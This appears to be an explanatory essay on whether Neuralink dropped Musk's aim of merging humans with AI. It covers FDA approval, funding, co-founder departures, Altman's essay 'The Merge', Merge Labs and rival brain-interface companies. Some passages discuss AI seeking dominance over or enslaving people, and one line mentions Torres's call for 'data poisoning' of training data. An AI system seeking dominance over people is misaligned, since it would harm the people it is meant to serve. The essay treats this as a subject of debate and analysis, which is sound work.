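Neuralink would have had to stress medicine whatever its founder wanted. The FDA weighs an implant's risks against its benefit for people with a particular condition, and falling behind AI is not a medical condition. The agency also offers "breakthrough" status, which gives a company more contact with its experts and priority review. According to MedTech Dive, the status is for devices that could treat life-threatening or irreversibly debilitating conditions more effectively. Neuralink has received it for restoring speech and for Blindsight, but no comparable route exists for merging with AI.

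The 2022 refusal cannot have caused the change in wording, though, because the white paper came out three years earlier and the announcement about "brain related ailments" came the year before. The reported objections were about the battery, some wires and how to remove the device, not about AI or what the company might do later. If regulation influenced Neuralink's language, it was because the company knew it would eventually need the FDA's permission. It was already dealing with the agency by July 2020, when Musk said that it had received a breakthrough designation.

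Investors are a less convincing explanation for the shift. Musk had supplied most of the company's money up to 2019. Neuralink announced rounds of $205 million in 2021, $280 million in 2023 and $650 million in 2025. Investors who wanted a return might have preferred a medical device with a clear market to a plan for saving humanity, and the 2021 announcement fits that idea.

When Neuralink raised $650 million in June 2025, it said it would use the money to give more patients access and to develop devices that "deepen the connection between biological and artificial intelligence". pharmaphorum's *Neuralink raises $650m to widen use of brain implants* quotes another line, about reaching more neurons and brain regions "to unlock new dimensions of human potential". AI thus appeared in the company's official language when it was asking for the most money. Bloomberg's *Neuralink Raises $650 Million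 in Late-Stage Funding Round* (2025) listed ARK Investment Management, Founders Fund and Sequoia Capital among at least 11 investors. Firms like these were investing heavily in AI that year, so they may have pushed the wording towards AI rather than away from it.

The statement also shows that the company had not moved steadily from AI to medicine. Its 2017 website mentioned neither. By 2021 its announcements were about medicine, and by 2025 they covered both. None of these descriptions included the argument about existential risk that Musk himself had often made, so the company had little language about AI risk to drop.

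### What the departures suggest

The AI aim may have faded among the people doing the work, while Musk continued to believe in it. The founding team did break up, and by August 2020 only three of the eight co-founders remained. Hodak announced in May 2021 that he had left, and then started another neurotechnology company, Science. Merolla left in 2022 and later founded a company that sells AI to businesses, and his departure left Seo as the last of the eight at Neuralink.

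This explanation would be strong if they had left over disagreements about AI, but the reported reasons are mostly about speed and, in Rapoport's case, safety. In 2020 the health news site STAT reported years of conflict at Neuralink, in which "rushed timelines" had clashed with the slower pace of science. Contrary Research, which writes about companies for investors, attributes the departures to a demanding pace and "divergent priorities". The second phrase could refer to a disagreement over merging with AI, and Hanson did say that each of the founders had wanted something different. But it could equally refer to a disagreement over which diseases to treat.

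Musk's fear of AI may have contributed indirectly. If superintelligence was coming soon, the company had to hurry, and its scientists objected to the rush. But Musk has also set unrealistic deadlines for cars and rockets, so he would probably have set them for brain implants even without that fear.

The best evidence of whether the aim faded comes from Seo, who has been at Neuralink from the beginning and now runs it day to day as president. In 2024 he gave no sign that fear of AI had drawn him to the field. By May 2026, however, he was giving a talk called "Inside the Race to Connect Brains and AI" at a Sequoia Capital event. According to Neuralink's summary, he would discuss how to build "the bridge between the human brain and AI". Musk's long-term goal was still there, whether Seo had come to share it or had learned to talk about it in front of investors.

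The idea of protection from AI had faded. The summary of Seo's talk describes a race and a bridge but mentions no threat that the bridge would protect people from. The 2025 funding statement presents a closer connection with AI as good in itself, much as Johnson had done at Kernel in 2016. Musk had moved some way in the same direction, from describing an AI that might turn on people to describing one that gets bored with them.

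The first of the three explanations accounts for most of the record. Medicine was the opening stage of the plan, and the company has said so fairly consistently since 2017. The need for FDA approval explains why that stage has lasted so long and why the company's public statements keep so closely to medicine. The departures explain less than they seem to, because they reflect what it is like to work for Musk more than anyone's view of AI.

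Musk's role in deciding Neuralink's direction has become more formal. In September 2018 he was the majority owner but held no executive position, and Jared Birchall, who manages his family's money, was listed as chief executive. In October 2026 a Tesla filing listed Musk as Neuralink's chief executive. The Wall Street Journal wrote that this put the title "back" on his résumé, so he had probably used it before. In 2017 he said Neuralink took up 3 to 5 percent of his time, and the title doesn't show that he now spends more time there. But he still owns more than half of the company, so if regulators ever allow it to operate on healthy people, he can decide whether it does, regardless of why its engineers joined.

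## Who else has taken up the idea of merging with AI?

Musk was not the only person in Silicon Valley to argue that merging with AI would protect people from it, though Neuralink's announcements left that argument out. Sam Altman had helped him look for someone to run Neuralink in early 2016. The following year, when he and Musk were co-chairs of OpenAI, Altman called merging with AI "probably our best-case scenario" in a short blog post, *The Merge*.

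### "One team"

Altman expected people to build AI smarter than themselves unless they destroyed themselves first. He argued that people and AI would then be like two species that both want to be dominant, and that they would come into conflict because only one can be. If they merged, they could be "one team" whose members care about each other's well-being. Otherwise, he guessed, humanity would be the "biological bootloader for digital intelligence". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system.

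Altman used "merging" much more loosely than Musk did, and he didn't mention bandwidth. He wrote that people could put electrodes in their brains or "all just become really close friends with a chatbot". He thought the merge would be gradual and had started a few years earlier, with phones that tell people what to do and social media feeds that determine how they feel.

Musk also said that phones had begun the merger, but he stressed the power they gave people. Altman described phone users as taking orders, and admitted that he had been getting "extremely addicted to the internet" until he made a real effort to resist. If the early stages of a merger look like that, people have lost some control over their own lives. Altman wrote that people still had to "figure out what a successful merge looks like".

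Altman's argument also assumes that AI would want to be dominant. Bostrom had given a reason to expect something like this, but what merging would add is less clear. An AI that cared about everyone's well-being would be safe even if it stayed separate, and merging with an AI that didn't care would still be dangerous. Altman's "one team" describes the result of successful alignment but not how to achieve it.

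Altman thought all this would probably happen sooner than most people expected, because computer hardware and the number of people working on AI were both growing exponentially. "Double exponential functions get away from you fast," he wrote. The mathematics is slightly off. If hardware and the workforce each double every two years, their combined growth after t years is:

2^(t/2) × 2^(t/2) = 2^t

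That doubles every year, which is faster but still an ordinary exponential. In a double exponential, the doubling time keeps shrinking, as it might if each AI designed better chips for the next one, a possibility Altman raised elsewhere in the post. By 2025 he was writing that "the merge happens slowly", according to TechRadar.

### Merge Labs

Ten years after helping to staff Neuralink, Altman was named as a co-founder of a competitor. In January 2026 OpenAI, which he runs, said it was investing in Merge Labs, a research company working on BCIs. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) lists six co-founders, including Altman "in a personal capacity". The company raised $252 million from OpenAI, Bain Capital, Gabe Newell and others, according to journalist Ashlee Vance's Core Memory article *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take*. TechInformed puts its reported valuation at about $850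 million. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the Financial Times had reported in August 2025 that Altman would not be investing in the company.

Three of the founders are scientists. Mikhail Shapiro is a professor at the California Institute of Technology, and Tyson Aflalo and Sumner Norman co-founded Forest Neurotech, a non-profit that builds ultrasound devices for imaging the brain. The other two, Alex Blania and Sandro Herbig, know Altman through World, a project to verify people's identities. Vance put Altman in touch with Norman in 2024, so he had some part in the events his article describes.

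Merge wants to reach far more neurons than existing implants do, without pushing hardware into brain tissue. Its first approach uses ultrasound, which can penetrate many centimetres into the brain, whereas electrodes like Neuralink's go in only a few millimetres. Norman told Core Memory that ultrasound can resolve details of about 100 microns, or a tenth of a millimetre. With 40,000 neurons in each cubic millimetre of cortex, a cube that size contains:

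0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 40,000 = 40 neurons

Each point in the image therefore blends the activity of about 40 cells. Ultrasound also usually detects that activity indirectly, through changes in blood flow that lag behind the neurons' firing by a second or more. Merge hopes to sharpen the signal by adding proteins to the neurons so that ultrasound can detect each cell's activity. Shapiro said that ultrasound might also alter brain activity, which would give Merge a way to send information into the brain.

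Most of this technology doesn't yet exist in a form that doctors could use. Vance presumes that a gene therapy would carry the proteins' genes into the neurons. But no current therapy spreads widely enough through the brain, and making enough for one adult would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. The ultrasound device might at first sit on the dura, which would still mean opening the skull, and only later move outside the head. Blania expects the work to take many years. On 1 September 2026, Merge and Butterfly Network, which makes chip-based ultrasound equipment, announced a partnership to develop ultrasound-based brain-computer interfaces (Business Wire's *Merge Labs and Butterfly Network Partner to Advance Ultrasound-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026)).

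Like Neuralink, Merge plans to start with patients and later offer its device to everyone else. Norman thinks restoration and augmentation "live on a continuum". A device that needed no surgery would suit premise 6, which involves billions of users, much better than Neuralink's implant does.

But neither OpenAI's statement nor the founders' interview with Vance gives AI risk as a reason for building it. OpenAI describes BCIs as a "natural, human-centered way for anyone to seamlessly interact with AI". Blania came closest to Musk's reasoning, because he became interested while thinking about how soon artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI about as capable as people, might arrive. He wanted people to be able to use AGI to imagine and understand more. He said a device for this was as important as AGI "because it makes this technology meaningful to us". Altman didn't take part in the interview,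 and may still believe what he wrote about conflict in 2017.

OpenAI also expects AI to "interpret intent" from limited and noisy brain signals. Software that infers what the signals leave out could make a weak brain connection far more useful, but it would also leave more to the AI's judgement, which Musk had hoped to avoid.

### Reasons that don't depend on danger

If researchers solved alignment, Altman's argument from conflict would no longer hold, and neither would much of Musk's case, though people might still want to keep up with AI. Blania would have as much reason to build his device as before.

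The same goes for Naomi Bashkansky, who resigned from OpenAI in July 2026 to join Conduit, a company that trains AI models to turn brain signals, recorded without surgery, into text. In *Why I'm leaving OpenAI to build telepathy*, Bashkansky (2026) predicts that in a couple of years people will mainly talk to their AIs by thinking, and that the AI will be "a natural, joyful extension of you". This sounds like Musk's "it's you", but Bashkansky's stated reasons for joining were the company's ambition, its people and the fun of the problems.

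Bashkansky imagines a researcher in 2027 who wears a headband while glancing over an AI agent's work. Every ten seconds, software turns the researcher's vague reactions into an instruction and sends it to the agent. The three sample instructions are between 62 and about 120 characters long. At Zheng and Meister's one bit per character, the link would carry 6 to 12 bits per second, no more than ordinary speech. It would save the researcher from having to speak or type, but wouldn't provide the enormous bandwidth Musk wanted. The software also sends each instruction without asking for approval, which causes no problems in the story because the instructions always match what the researcher wants.

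Ray Kurzweil has looked forward to merging with machines for decades, largely for its own sake, as a way for people to become more than they are. Oreskovic (2026), in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*, reports that in September 2026 he became an adviser to Subsense, a start-up working on a brain interface that would use inhaled nanoparticles instead of surgery.

A merger meant to prevent a disaster has to achieve much more than one pursued for either of these motives. It has to reach nearly everyone in time and affect the AI's goals, whereas a company can succeed with a headband that a few million people enjoy using.

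### Neuralink's former founders and its rivals

Max Hodak, who has said that whether people will merge with AI depends on what "merge" means, now runs Science Corporation. Its first product on the market is a retinal implant for people with a form of macular degeneration. The company began selling it in Europe in the summer of 2026 and has raised about $490 million since 2021, according to Inside BCI's *Science Corporation names Darius Shahida President* (2026). In *Max Hodak*, an interview with Nuwer (2026), he described AI as part of a new industrial revolution that could transform the treatment of cancer, heart disease and brain degeneration. He complained that regulation delays new therapies by years, even for people who are dying.

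Benjamin Rapoport, who left Neuralink largely over safety, co-founded Precision Neuroscience. The company makes a thin film of electrodes that sits on the surface of the brain, which the FDA cleared in April 2025 for up to 30 days of use. Dina (2026) reports in *'The brain can recover'* that Precision raised $250 million in September 2026 at a valuation of just over $1 billion. Bill Ackman, whose investment firm co-led the round, spoke of helping people with neurological injuries. Experts told The New York Times that surface electrodes carry less risk of infection or scarring than electrodes inside the brain. Surface electrodes make sense for patients, but if merging with AI depended on reading individual cells, it would probably need something closer to Neuralink's threads.

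In October 2026, Paradromics said it was developing BCIs "to restore and enhance human capabilities". It therefore accepts enhancement as a goal alongside medicine, even though it has questioned whether removing a communication bottleneck would let people transcend themselves. Accepting enhancement still falls well short of endorsing a merger with AI.

Synchron, another competitor, threads its electrodes through a vein to avoid opening the skull, and has tested them in people with paralysis. Medical work like Synchron's and Precision's doesn't show whether a company accepts or rejects merging as a goal, since Neuralink has also treated only patients so far.

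### "Digital eschatology"

Émile Torres, a philosopher who studies ideas about human extinction, sees the merge as part of a wider push to digitise humanity. In *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, an essay for The Nation, Torres (2026) calls the belief that digital beings will and should replace biological ones "digital eschatology" (eschatology means beliefs about the end of the world). Torres attributes this belief to Altman, Musk, Kurzweil and the Google co-founder Larry Page, among others, and even to Yudkowsky, who wants to halt the development of superintelligence.

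Altman told The New Yorker in 2016 that the "full-on-crazy version" of a merge was uploading people's brains to the cloud, and added, "I'd love that." He later signed up with the start-up Nectome to have his brain digitised when he dies. Torres argues that uploaded people would be a new species, because they would have no bodies, would never age and could share memories at will. Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions*, a 2026 essay, concludes that Altman's way of saving humanity from extinction is itself a form of extinction.

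Torres accepts that people have been merging with tools since the first stone scrapers, and doesn't object to pacemakers or to electrodes for Parkinson's disease. Torres cares whether a technology improves human life or replaces humans with something else, and worries that small steps will get people used to the larger step of replacement. Torres asked a class of 350 students whether they knew of anyone in the class who had used a chatbot to produce an entire assignment, and two-thirds raised their hands. This is weak evidence of how common the practice was, because they could have been thinking of the same few classmates. Torres also cites a survey in which 72 percent of American teenagers said they used AI for companionship, which resembles the friendship with chatbots that Altman described.

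The best reply to Torres is that a brain interface isn't an upload. Altman doesn't mention uploading in *The Merge*, and someone using Merge Labs' device would still have a body, grow old and die. By Torres's standard, the device seems to belong with the electrodes for Parkinson's disease. Norman's continuum has no obvious stopping point, which gives the worry about small steps some support, but a person can want a faster link to a computer without wanting to live inside one. Torres also writes that people will be enslaved "by Altman's own account" and calls this Altman's best case, but Altman had described enslavement as something that could happen without a merge.

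Torres raises a stronger objection in asking who would be allowed to merge. Shapiro says Merge wants as many people as possible to be able to use its technology, and Musk wanted billions to have implants. Even at $200,000 a person, gene therapy for a billion people would cost $200 trillion, more than the world economy produces in a year. The price would probably fall with mass production, but the first users would be rich or have rich backers. Musk should share this worry, given his fear of a monopoly.

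Critics have also questioned whether merged people would remain separate from one another. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Merge We're Not Ready For* (2026) points to science fiction in which advanced technology leads people to combine their minds, such as a Greg Egan story about two lovers who become a single digital entity. Fiction is poor evidence about what people will do, but Musk's plan for spreading power depends on billions of people with direct links to AI, and perhaps to each other, continuing to make their own decisions.

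Torres wants people to resist through boycotts, protests, regulation and "data poisoning" (corrupting the material companies use to train AI). Hyperdimensional, which quotes Altman's essay in its own case for merging, doubts that society will hold AI back. If it is right, people who refuse to merge would stay biologically human but would not stay in charge. But if people can still stop the development of superintelligence, as Torres believes, they won't need to keep up with it.
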